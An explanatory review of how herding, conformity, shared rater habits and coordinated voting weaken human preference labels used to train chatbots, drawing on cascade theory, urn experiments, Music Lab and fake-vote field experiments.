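# Herding, social influence and coordinated manipulation in human preference data

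## What is preference data, and why should raters judge independently?

Preference data consists of recorded judgments, called preference labels, about which of two answers to a prompt is better. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these labels to steer how the models answer, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater is anyone whose judgment becomes a label, whether a paid annotator, a forum user or a visitor to a site that compares chatbots.

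Comparisons are popular because nobody has a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A single label is still weak evidence, because raters hurry, misread and have odd tastes. Developers therefore collect many labels and rely on the mistakes cancelling out, which happens if raters make them independently. If raters copy one another, share the same habits or have agreed in advance how to vote, their mistakes lean in the same direction and don't cancel.

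### From a comparison to a trained model

The process starts with a language model that has already learned from example answers. It produces two answers to a prompt, and a rater picks one. If several raters judge the same pair, the developer must combine their choices, for instance by majority. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this as a separate step. The developer then uses the choices to train a second model, called a reward model, that scores answers to prompts. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

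Raters see only a small fraction of the answers a chatbot will give. The reward model scores the rest, so a consistent tendency in the labels, such as favoring long answers, can affect the scores of answers that no rater read. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the language model on the labels without a separate reward model, but they use the same kind of labels, so the same concern about raters applies.

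Labels come from several sources, which differ in what a rater can see. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. The buyer and a vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the labels arrive in weekly batches. Raters often grade how much better one answer is than the other. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which the researchers reduced to a win or loss for training.

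Companies also collect labels through their products. ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side and let them choose, while other chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which let users rate one answer but not compare two. An arena is a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and the site combines the votes into a ranking. The best known, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), also allows ties. Some companies train on such votes, and others only use them to evaluate models. Researchers can also build labels from old forum votes by taking two replies to the same post and treating the higher-scoring one as preferred. Voters may never have compared the two replies, and they could often see the score so far.

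### The Bradley–Terry model and what it averages

The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Give each answer a score, and let d be the score of A minus the score of B. Then:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. To fit the model, a developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The developer calculates that probability by multiplying the probabilities of the individual labels, which assumes that the labels are independent, like separate coin tosses. A vote that a rater copied from the previous rater therefore gets the same weight as a vote that someone thought about.

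The formula also gives each answer a single score, as if all raters wanted the same thing and differed only by chance. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the case where raters have different preferences and the data does not record who gave each label. They proved that the fitted scores then rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average share of wins against the others.

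Their paper contains a three-option example. With the groups of raters spelled out, it looks like this:

| Share of raters | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 60% | A, B, C |
| 30% | B, C, A |
| 10% | C, B, A |

A beats both B and C with 60% of raters, so it would win any two-way vote. B beats C with 90% of raters and has the highest average win rate, at 65% compared with 60% for A and 25% for C. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count each option as tying with itself, which gives 0.57 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.33 for C, and the same order.) Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the pairwise results puts B about 0.15 above A, which predicts that 54% of raters prefer B to A, when 40% actually do. In the original example, the majority values A so highly that A also has the highest average value, 6 compared with 2.8 for B, so strength of preference does not explain why B wins.

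The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly at random and a score that can take any value for each option. Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly, at best. If the disagreement is only noise that is independent and of the same kind for every option, the fitted order does match the order of average value. But a small change in the pool of raters can change the result. If 4% of the raters in the example moved from the "B, C, A" group to the "A, B, C" group, A would come first. Borda count also gives raters a reason to misstate their preferences, and some voting attacks exploit this.

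### What correlated errors cost

Suppose now that raters do want the same thing and merely make errors. Averaging n independent judgments divides the variance of the error, a measure of its typical size, by n. If any two raters' errors have correlation r, the variance of the average is larger than that by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, because each rater's error partly repeats the errors of the other n − 1. Dividing n by this factor gives the effective number of raters, meaning the number of independent raters who would carry as much information:

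effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Raters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of r = 0.5, five raters count as about 1.7 independent raters, and a hundred count as about 2. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, however many raters the developer hires. The same limit appears in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) for votes among AI agents.

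The formula rests on assumptions that real raters will not quite meet. All raters are equally accurate, every two raters have the same correlation, and every vote has the same weight. Also, r is a correlation between errors and not between votes. Two raters who both pick the better answer because it is better agree without any loss of information. To measure r, then, one needs trusted answers to check against, and for questions of taste it isn't obvious that there are any. (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and argue that many labels do not record a real preference in the first place.)

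Paid raters usually work in groups, with many at the same vendor or in the same region. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) applied the formula to that case. If 1,000 raters are in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, they count as about 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is only an illustration. They write that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters, which is a rather large gap because the effective number of raters depends so much on it.

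The closest measurements come from AI judges, which developers often use in place of people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) created ten judges by prompting five freely downloadable models in two ways each, then had them pick the better answer in 1,133 pairs with trusted labels. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so the ten provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 92% of the time on 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

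Ignoring shared errors among judges can change a study's conclusions. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 pairs and tested whether the judges significantly favoured one set of answers over another. On one type of question, 28% of the samples gave a significant result when the test treated every vote as independent but not when it allowed for shared errors. On two other types the figure was at most 2%, so the effect depends heavily on the type of question. The researchers also caution that the effective number describes the variance of an average and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

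*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result, with nine AI judges equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about a thousand items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. People may well be more varied than AI models, which often have similar training, so none of these figures transfers directly to human raters.

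A low effective number reduces precision, which a developer can fix by adding labels from other, unconnected raters. A bias in one direction is harder to fix. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a hypothetical condition, such as strain from hours of distressing material, that affects 20% of labels and raises the chance of choosing one style of answer by 15 percentage points. The overall preference for that style then rises by 3 points, whether the correlation between raters is zero or 0.2, and collecting a million labels under the same conditions would not remove the increase. In a Bradley–Terry model, a rise from 50% to 53% widens the score gap by about 0.12.

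### Three sources of dependence

Raters can lose their independence through herding, where they see earlier judgments and drift towards the popular choice. For example, on a forum that displays a running score, someone who would have chosen B alone may choose A because it is ahead. Votes can also line up without anyone seeing another person's vote when raters belong to the same rater community, a group that shares a forum, workplace, set of instructions or culture. In coordinated manipulation, people act together on purpose to move a result, or one person does so with many accounts.

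We should distinguish these because they call for different remedies. Hiding earlier votes should stop herding, but it does nothing about a shared rulebook and little about a group that planned its votes elsewhere. They can also occur together, as in a forum with visible scores, its own culture and a ring of accounts that vote as a block.

All three are hard to spot in the finished data because they raise agreement between raters, which people often take as a sign of quality. Suppose five raters each have a 70% chance of picking the better answer. If they judge separately, all five agree only about 17% of the time, and when they do, they are right nearly 99% of the time. If the last four copy the first, all five always agree but are right only 70% of the time. The copied labels look far better if judged by agreement. Checking each rater against the developer's own answers doesn't expose the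 problem, since every rater scores 70% in both cases. To detect it, one would have to check whether the raters get the same items wrong.

Coyne lists agreement between raters and answers supplied by the developer as the two main ways to validate labels. Common measures of agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, correct for chance agreement but not for copying or shared bias. Some collection methods also push raters toward agreement. When screening rater applicants for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, OpenAI's researchers used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a "soft" cutoff. They also answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic's researchers did not filter raters by agreement in their 2022 work, but they kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases.

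Whether raters should agree with the developer depends on their role. Coyne distinguishes raters who stand in for the developer from raters who supply independent evidence or represent the public. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. If that is the aim, common instructions are useful and agreement with the developer is a sensible goal, but a rater who copies a colleague still adds no information about what the developer would have chosen. If the raters are supposed to represent the public, pressure to agree removes the differences that the developer was trying to collect.

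### How little developers publish

Outsiders mostly cannot tell how common any of this is in commercial data. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. Contracts with data vendors often forbid publication by default. OpenAI released its instructions to InstructGPT raters but later deleted them. Lambert links to a recovered copy in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, and describes the path from training data to model behaviour as largely unaudited.

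*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, is one exception. It gives the recruitment method and the exact instructions for 3,603 paid raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The instructions told raters to go by their own opinion, not an external rubric.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best general guide to what the large companies disclose. It scores thirteen developers on how openly they describe where their data comes from. The average was 31%. Google got 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8% and xAI zero. IBM got 100%, so it is evidently possible to disclose more. These scores cover all training data, including web pages and licensed text, so they are only a weak guide to disclosure about preference labels. The index also covers the instructions that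 companies give to data workers, and the workers' pay, location and protections, but none of its 100 indicators covers whether raters can see one another's choices.

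## How can seeing earlier choices lead a group astray?

A rater who can see earlier votes has good reason to consider them, because the earlier voters may have noticed something she missed. Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) independently showed how this can go wrong even when everybody reasons well and nobody is afraid to disagree. Both describe what economists now call an information cascade, a sequence in which people find it sensible to copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so that later choices add no information.

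### How a cascade starts

Banerjee gives the example of 100 people who arrive one at a time at two neighboring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Of these, 99 favor B, but the one person with a tip for A arrives first and goes to A. The second person can work out what that tip was. It cancels her own, which leaves only the 51% belief, so she goes to A as well. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All 100 people end up at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

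If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after him. Banerjee calls the harm her sensible choice does to the others a "herd externality".

The version by Bikhchandani and colleagues is easier to put numbers on. Suppose raters are labeling which of two answers is better, and each answer is equally likely to be the better one. Every rater forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time. The raters vote in turn, and each can see the earlier votes but not the impressions behind them. A rater whose evidence is balanced tosses a coin.

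The first rater votes for whichever answer she thinks is better. The second rater can infer her impression from her vote. If his own impression agrees with hers, he votes the same way, and if it disagrees, the two impressions cancel out and he tosses a coin to decide.

Suppose the first two votes both went to A, but the third rater's own impression favors B. The first vote gives odds of 7 to 3 that A is better. The second vote is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin toss. After a first vote for A, the second rater also votes for A 85% of the time if A is better and 65% of the time if B is. Together the two votes give odds of about 3 to 1 for A. The third rater's own impression, taken alone, gives odds of 7 to 3 for B. When she combines it with the two votes, A still has a 57% chance of being better, so she votes for A.

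Copying becomes rational at this point. The fourth rater knows that the third would have voted for A anyway, so he learns nothing from her vote. He faces the same odds as she did and also votes for A, as does everyone after him. If the first two votes differ, they cancel, and the third rater is in the same position as the first.

| First two votes | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both for the better answer | 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ | 59.5% |
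| Both for the worse answer | 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ | 19.5% |
| One for each | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ | 21% |

After a split, the next two votes have the same chances again. Correct cascades therefore eventually form in 59.5/79, or 75.3%, of all sequences, and wrong cascades in the other 24.7%. After ten votes, only about one sequence in 2,500 still has no cascade.

If eleven raters with the same 70% accuracy vote without seeing one another's choices, their majority is wrong only when at least six of them are wrong, which has a 7.8% chance of happening. Visible votes thus make a wrong result about three times as likely. The gap widens with more raters. A majority of 101 independent raters would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times, while 101 raters who see the earlier votes still go wrong about 25% of the time.

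Each rater becomes more accurate by copying. A rater late in the sequence is right about 75% of the time, compared with 70% when judging alone. The loss of accuracy appears only in the combined result, so checking raters one by one would again miss it.

The 25% figure is based on raters flipping a coin when their evidence is balanced. If they always went with their own impression instead, second votes would be more informative and about 15.5% of sequences would end up wrong.

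A long cascade also looks far more convincing than it is. In the example, a hundred votes for A and none for B justify about 75% confidence in A, the same as two votes for A. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to news stories with an AI-generated credibility label. The paper proves that an observer who treats every vote as new evidence becomes overconfident in proportion to the number of votes, while the real evidence in the tally stays bounded. The Bradley–Terry model also treats every vote as new evidence.

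The two original papers also suggest some remedies. Banerjee showed that people who don't yet know their place in line may all agree to stop the first few deciders from seeing anyone else's choice. In the other paper's model, showing raters the earlier impressions as well as the votes would help, because a long enough run of contrary impressions would eventually change the group's choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues also stress that cascades are fragile. Even a very long one rests on little evidence, so a modest piece of new public information can reverse it. On a forum, that might be a credible correction posted under a popular reply.

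### What people do in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory by having six people guess in turn which of two urns was being used. Each person privately saw a ball drawn from that urn, then guessed publicly, for money. The ball indicated the right urn two-thirds of the time. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made copying rational, but people whose own ball contradicted the cascade went against it more than 25% of the time.

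A sequence of six people is too short to show whether a cascade lasts. In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (2007), Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 people. Nearly all of these should, in theory, contain a cascade that never breaks. In a working-paper version, they reported unbroken cascades in only 17 of 206 sequences of 20 people and 8 of 116 sequences of 40. A typical cascade lasted a few guesses, broke, and then formed again.

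Of the people who broke a cascade, 84% had seen a ball that contradicted it, so a break gave later guessers information. About 75% of the people who guessed next went with their own ball. The results fit a model in which people count their own ball as if it were about 2.5 balls. When the evidence was balanced, 85% followed their own ball instead of choosing at random. In the worked example, that habit would reduce the share of wrong cascades from 25% to 19%. Mistakes were still fairly persistent. When a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right only about 21% of the time, although a right cascade gave way to a wrong one in less than 6% of cases.

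How long cascades last seems to depend heavily on how good the private evidence is. When balls were right five times in nine, Goeree and colleagues found unbroken cascades in 5 of 172 sequences, and at six times in nine, in 20 of 150. But they also ran one extra session with balls that were right three times in four, and there 28 of 30 sequences of 20 people had an unbroken cascade. The 70% accuracy in the worked example lies between the last two conditions, somewhere on the way from rare to nearly universal. One session isn't much to go on. Still, it would be rash to conclude that people copy too little for cascades to matter, at least for raters who are reasonably good at the task. (A cascade among better raters is also less likely to be a wrong one.)

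The reluctance to copy shows up across many experiments. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 of them and found that the average person went against her own evidence only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right. She should have done so whenever it was more likely to be wrong than right. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on that paper, argued that Weizsäcker had overestimated the bias. In a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions, they found that people made the best choice 60% of the time when they should have contradicted their own evidence, compared with his estimate of 44%. When people should have followed their own evidence, they did so 92% of the time.

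People in a more realistic task also copied less than the theory implies. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to 480 sequences of 11 people who judged whether a news item was real or fake. An AI label was right 75% of the time and unaided people about 51.5%, so perfectly rational judges would all have followed the label. In the groups that saw the label after forming their own view, the average person gave the label about half as much weight as their own view.

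This stubbornness makes individuals somewhat less accurate, but it is good for the group. As in the restaurant example, when a person follows her own evidence, others can learn something about it from her choice.

Seeing others' choices can also make people more accurate. In *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), 606 people guessed an urn's majority color over 20 rounds. Each person got a new ball every round, which had a 60% chance of matching the majority color. People who saw their group's guesses were right more often than people who saw only their own balls. Seeing guesses helped even when everyone could see all the balls and the guesses therefore added no evidence. This is probably because people relied on others' reasoning when the balls drawn were almost evenly split between the two colors.

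However, this experiment measured how often individuals were right, and in the cascade model individuals also gain from copying. A developer needs the whole group's information, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four when people saw one another's guesses and not one another's balls.

These findings also apply to preferences only up to a point, because two raters may reasonably prefer different replies, whereas an urn has a right answer. Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers proved in *Social learning with private and common values* that when people also differ in taste, their choices reveal the truth as the sequence grows, under weak conditions. Roughly, differences in taste leave some people close to indifferent, so their private evidence still decides what they choose. But progress toward the truth can be erratic, and a developer cannot count on five labels for a pair to reveal it.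 None of these experiments used preference labels, so cascades among raters remain an inference from studies of urns and news stories.

### Conformity, anchoring and attention

Raters who learn nothing about quality from earlier votes can still conform, going along with the group to avoid standing out. The classic evidence comes from Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, which van de Rijt (2019) reanalyzed in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. Asch asked people which of three lines matched another line in length, a question with an obvious answer. Before the real participant spoke, five to eight actors gave the same wrong answer. Participants gave that wrong answer 37% of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, the figure fell to 9%.

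The size of that drop helps to distinguish conformity from treating the votes as evidence. One dissenter among eight changes the tally only from 8–0 to 7–1. If a participant treated each answer as an independent signal with 70% accuracy, the odds would still favor the majority's answer by about 69 to 1 after she counted her own contrary impression, so she should follow a 7–1 majority almost as readily as a unanimous one. But a person who dislikes being the only one to disagree gains an ally. The distinction isn't perfect, because a unanimous group might also make people doubt their eyesight. Van de Rijt cites a review of 133 conformity studies, most of which found less conformity than Asch's 37%. He also argues that pressure of this strength is too weak to keep a false answer going in a population.

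Payment can also create pressure to conform. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the urn experiment, added a version that rewarded people for conforming to others, and observed substantial cascades. A data vendor that grades raters by how often they match their colleagues would create a similar incentive if raters could see or guess their colleagues' choices.

Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer or number that one sees. It can happen without an audience and even when the anchor is uninformative, but timing matters. Lu and colleagues compared people who saw the AI label before forming their own view with people who saw it afterward. Those who saw it before gave it as much weight as about 6.1 other participants' judgments, compared with 3.5 for those who saw it afterward. The label's accuracy cannot explain the difference because it was the same for both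 groups. However, these figures are ratios, so giving less weight to other people's judgments would also raise them. The label was also informative, so the experiment mixes anchoring with sensible learning. Tests of anchoring in annotation are closer to the situation of a rater who sees a suggested label.

Earlier votes can also affect which answers people look at, before they judge them. Suppose a forum lists replies by score, and 10% of the people who read either of two equally good replies vote for it. If 1,000 people read the top reply and 300 scroll down to the other, the scores are 100 and 30. A developer who turns these scores into a preference label would record a clear win for the top reply, even though readers liked both equally. Van de Rijt deliberately excluded this mechanism by considering only cases where people could see every option equally easily.

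### What each route predicts

The four routes can produce the same lopsided tally, but changing what raters see should affect each route differently. These predictions follow from how each route works, and only Asch's dissenter result is a direct test.

| Route | Hide the vote counts | Shuffle the order of the answers | Show one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from earlier votes | Copying stops | No change | Depends on how raters read the majority |
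| Conformity | Pressure falls, unless raters know one another's views anyway | No change | Large drop in copying |
| Anchoring | Stops if the count was the anchor, but a suggested label still has its pull | Helps only if the anchor is whichever answer comes first | Little change for a rater who has already seen the anchor |
| Attention | Continues if the site still sorts by votes | The advantage no longer goes to the same answer each time | Little change unless the ranking changes |

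The entry for inference needs some explanation. In the worked example, a rater who understands cascades knows that a hundred votes for A contain about as much evidence as the first two. If she sees one vote for B and assumes it reflects a real impression, she has reason to use her own judgment again. A rater who counts all hundred votes as separate evidence will give that vote little weight. Experiments cited by Agranov and colleagues suggest that people often overlook such dependence between sources, but the guesses that followed a break in the urn experiments suggest otherwise.

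In the cascade model, shuffling the order in which raters vote (as opposed to shuffling the answers) leaves the chance of a wrong cascade at 25%, because all raters are equally accurate. It would help if the same people, such as a reply's most eager fans, otherwise always voted first.

A forum that shows scores and ranks replies by them probably has several of these problems. If it hid the scores but kept the ranking, readers would still pay more attention to the early leader. To measure how much each problem contributes, the forum could hide scores in a random half of its threads and shuffle the replies in another, independently chosen random half. If shuffling changed the votes in threads without scores, that would suggest attention plays a role. Inference and conformity are harder to tell apart, but the forum could show some voters the tally while keeping their own votes private. Those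 voters could still learn from the tally but would have much less reason to fear standing out.

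## What did artificial markets and voting experiments find?

The urn experiments had a right answer, and their longest sequences had only 40 people. Taste is harder to study because a hit song's sales can't show whether people liked it best or it happened to get ahead early, when the market runs only once. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this problem by building an online music market, Music Lab, and running several copies of it side by side.

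### Music Lab

The 14,341 participants came mostly from a website popular with American teenagers. They saw a menu of 48 songs by bands that almost nobody knew. Anyone who clicked on a song heard it, rated it from one to five stars and could then download it for free.

The site assigned people at random to separate "worlds". In the independent world, they saw only the names of the bands and songs. In each of eight influence worlds, they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. Salganik and colleagues put about 700 people in each influence world and about 1,400 in the independent one.

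They ran this design twice, with different people. In the grid experiment (7,149 people), the songs appeared in three columns, in a random order for each person, with download counts beside them. In the ranked experiment (7,192 people), the influence worlds listed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, while the independent world kept a random order. Popularity was therefore a stronger signal in the ranked list than in the grid.

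The parallel worlds make it possible to separate influence from quality. All eight influence worlds had the same songs, the same starting counts and the same kind of visitors, so quality can't explain a song doing well in one and badly in another. Luck might still explain it, since any two groups of 700 people will differ a little. To measure how much difference luck alone would produce, Salganik and colleagues randomly split the independent world into two halves of about 700, compared them, and repeated this 1,000 times. If the influence worlds differ from one another by more than these halves do, the visible counts must be responsible.

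The independent world also provides a measure of a song's quality, which is how often people download it when they can't see what others downloaded. This measure is close to what a developer wants from preference labels.

Both of the main measures use a song's market share, its downloads divided by all downloads in that world. For inequality, the researchers used the Gini coefficient:

G = (sum of the differences in share over all ordered pairs of songs) / (2 × number of songs)

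The Gini coefficient is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets them all. With only two songs, a 75–25 split would give 0.25. Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two influence worlds, across all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. If a song got 5% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another, the difference for that pair would be 3 percentage points.

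In both experiments, all eight influence worlds were more unequal than the independent world, and success was less predictable. Both effects were larger in the ranked experiment. Salganik and colleagues published the values only as bar charts, but in the supplement they report that the chance of an influence world being less unequal than a random half of the independent world was below 1% in the grid experiment and below 0.1% in the ranked one. The same limits held for unpredictability.

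Quality still mattered. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The rankings of middling songs varied most.

The comparison between the two experiments is weaker than the comparisons within each. The participants were different (36% female in the grid experiment, 74% in the ranked one), and the ranked list changed both which songs people saw first and how clearly they saw the counts. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) cites a later experiment by Hogg and Lerman in which an item's position mattered twice as much as social influence. So some of the apparently stronger influence in the ranked experiment probably comes from people starting at the top of the list.

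### Choosing what to try

Epstein and colleagues describe a reanalysis of Music Lab by Krumme and colleagues, who found that download counts affected which song people played, but not whether they downloaded it after hearing it. This makes sense, since the median participant played only one of the 48 songs and needed some way to pick it.

It may also explain a failed replication, in which Antenore and colleagues ran a similar experiment in a supervised computer lab with only ten songs and found no effect of social influence. Epstein and colleagues attribute this to the small number of songs, because participants had time to try them all.

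If this held generally, it would be reassuring for preference data. A rater comparing two answers side by side doesn't need a vote count to decide what to read, but a forum reader with 300 replies to choose from is in much the same position as a Music Lab visitor.

Epstein and colleagues found social influence even where people could judge an item at a glance, which suggests that the reassurance is limited. They built a site where visitors voted for AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals, such as a cross between a hammerhead shark and a macaw. Half of the site's 16 worlds displayed each picture's vote count and enlarged the popular pictures. Half the worlds used a list, and the other half used a cloud of pictures that visitors could take in at once. All the list worlds sorted pictures by votes, even those that hid the counts, so comparing them separates the effect of visible popularity from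 that of position.

In Epstein and colleagues' fitted model, showing popularity in the list layout raised the Gini coefficient from about 0.62 to 0.70 and unpredictability from about 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points. Tastes also diverged, with most worlds favoring animals with a head, eyes and a nose, while voters in several of the influence worlds came to prefer eyeless underwater creatures. Epstein and colleagues see this variety as a benefit for culture, but it would be a problem for a developer who wants to know what people in general prefer, because the answer would depend on which world supplied the votes.

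The study was small, with 549 voters and 2,370 votes, or about 148 per world. The researchers had planned for 1,000 participants but stopped early, without looking at the results, when the pandemic reduced media interest in the site. The result for inequality is more solid than the one for unpredictability. The researchers followed their registered plan for inequality but changed the measure of unpredictability afterward. The unpredictability test also treats six pairs of worlds per condition as separate observations, although each world appears in three of those pairs, so it probably overstates the evidence.

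### Turning popularity upside down

In Music Lab, early leads arose by chance and often went to good songs. To test the effect of false popularity, Salganik and Watts ran a new music market for *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), with 12,207 participants and again 48 songs in a ranked list. After a start-up period, they inverted the download counts in two worlds. The most popular song swapped counts and list positions with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least popular, and so on. From then on, real downloads added to these counts.

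Some songs falsely shown as popular did become popular, though the very best songs recovered over time. The inversion also weakened the relationship between a song's appeal and its popularity and reduced total downloads, presumably because people used their few listens on worse songs.

Van de Rijt, who argues for self-correction, counted the downloads of the two songs that had swapped top and bottom place. Among the later half of participants, the formerly top song had 75 downloads and the formerly bottom song 74 in one inverted world, and 99 and 58 in the other. This can be read as evidence for or against self-correction. The better song overcame the worst position on the page, but in one world it only drew level with the song that had originally ranked last.

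### One false vote

In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested the effect of a single false vote on a live news site that resembled Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive a false upvote, a false downvote or neither. According to the encyclopedia article *Social influence bias*, 4,049 comments received the false upvote and 1,942 the false downvote.

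MIT News reported that the first person to view a falsely upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first viewer of an untouched comment. The increase is relative, so a 10% chance would become about 13%. Viewers did not compensate with extra downvotes. By the end, these comments were rated 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating.

False downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but they also attracted upvotes from people who apparently thought the comment had been treated unfairly, and the two canceled out in the final ratings. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, told MIT News that the site's generally positive voting culture might explain why false upvotes and false downvotes had different effects.

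Muchnik and colleagues could rule out higher placement on the page as the reason popular comments collected votes. *Meta*, a forum post that quotes their paper, notes that the site did not sort comments by popularity. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, wrote that the team found little evidence that an upvote attracted a different crowd, such as people who vote up everything they see. The same groups of users cast a larger proportion of upvotes, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

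The researchers detected herding in politics, culture and society, and business, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news. The roughly 4,000 upvoted comments were spread over all the topics, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect in any one of them.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself and found a different pattern. Every two minutes, one program picked a new post and another picked a new comment. Each gave its pick a false upvote, a false downvote or no vote, with equal probability, after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the researchers recorded the score and subtracted their own vote. The final data covered 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments.

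| | After a false upvote | After a false downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, Muchnik and colleagues | Final rating 25% higher | No lasting difference |
| Reddit posts | Final score 11% higher | Final score 5% lower |
| Reddit comments | No significant change in the average | Final score 37% lower |

Reddit ranks comments by score and, at the time, showed only the top 200 by default. A downvoted comment may therefore have been hidden before anyone could upvote it. This can't fully explain the result, because an early upvote should then have helped a comment just as much. The averages are also less reliable because a few comments get enormous scores. The pattern remained when Glenski and Weninger removed the top 1%, but tests that compared the whole distribution of scores did detect an effect of upvotes on comments too.

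The two experiments are good evidence that one early vote can change the final score on a real site. Their results differ on whether people correct unfair downvotes, and I would not assume that the answer carries over from one site to another. Asking voters whether they were influenced is unlikely to help, because Reddit users in a survey cited by Glenski and Weninger said that social influence had little effect on how they voted.

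### Do these errors correct themselves?

Van de Rijt accepts that people follow the crowd in all these settings. His objection is that they rarely follow it closely enough to keep a bad option on top. Let A be the option that fewer people would choose on their own, and suppose that A has an early lead. The lead can last only if the process reaches a point where:

chance that the next person chooses A ≥ A's share of the choices so far

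If the next person's chance of choosing A is lower than A's current share, that share tends to fall. The person after her then sees a smaller lead and is even less likely to choose A. So a crowd can be strongly influenced and still correct itself, as long as each new group favors A by a smaller margin than the one it sees.

In his example, only 15% of people would choose A on their own, but 95% of the early group happened to choose it. The next group gives equal weight to its own taste and the tally, so 55% of its members choose A. That is 40 points higher than if they had chosen alone, but still well below 95%. If the two groups are the same size, the tally drops to 75%, and only 45% of the third group chooses A.

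Van de Rijt applied this test to six earlier studies in which people saw inflated support for an option that was worse than its rival or no better. The studies include Asch's line-matching task and the inverted music market. The table shows results from the others, for which he converted donations, ratings and signatures into shares.

| Choice | Displayed share for A | Later share for A |
|---|---|---|
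| Urn guesses (Goeree and colleagues) | 90% | 77% |
| Petitions, over a million signatures against fewer than 100 | 99% | 52% |
| Crowdfunding, four early donations against one | 80% | 66% |
| Crowdfunding, four early donations against none | 100% | 89% |
| Product reviews, four early positive ratings against none | 100% | 54% |
| Two glasses of the same wine | 100% | 66% |
| Wine with vinegar in it against normal wine | 88% | 17% |

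The later share is lower in every row. In the inverted music market, the better song also gained on the worse one in all 20 pairs where the inversion had put the worse song ahead. These results are fairly strong evidence that lock-in is unusual, because the studies involve quite different choices and nobody designed them to show self-correction.

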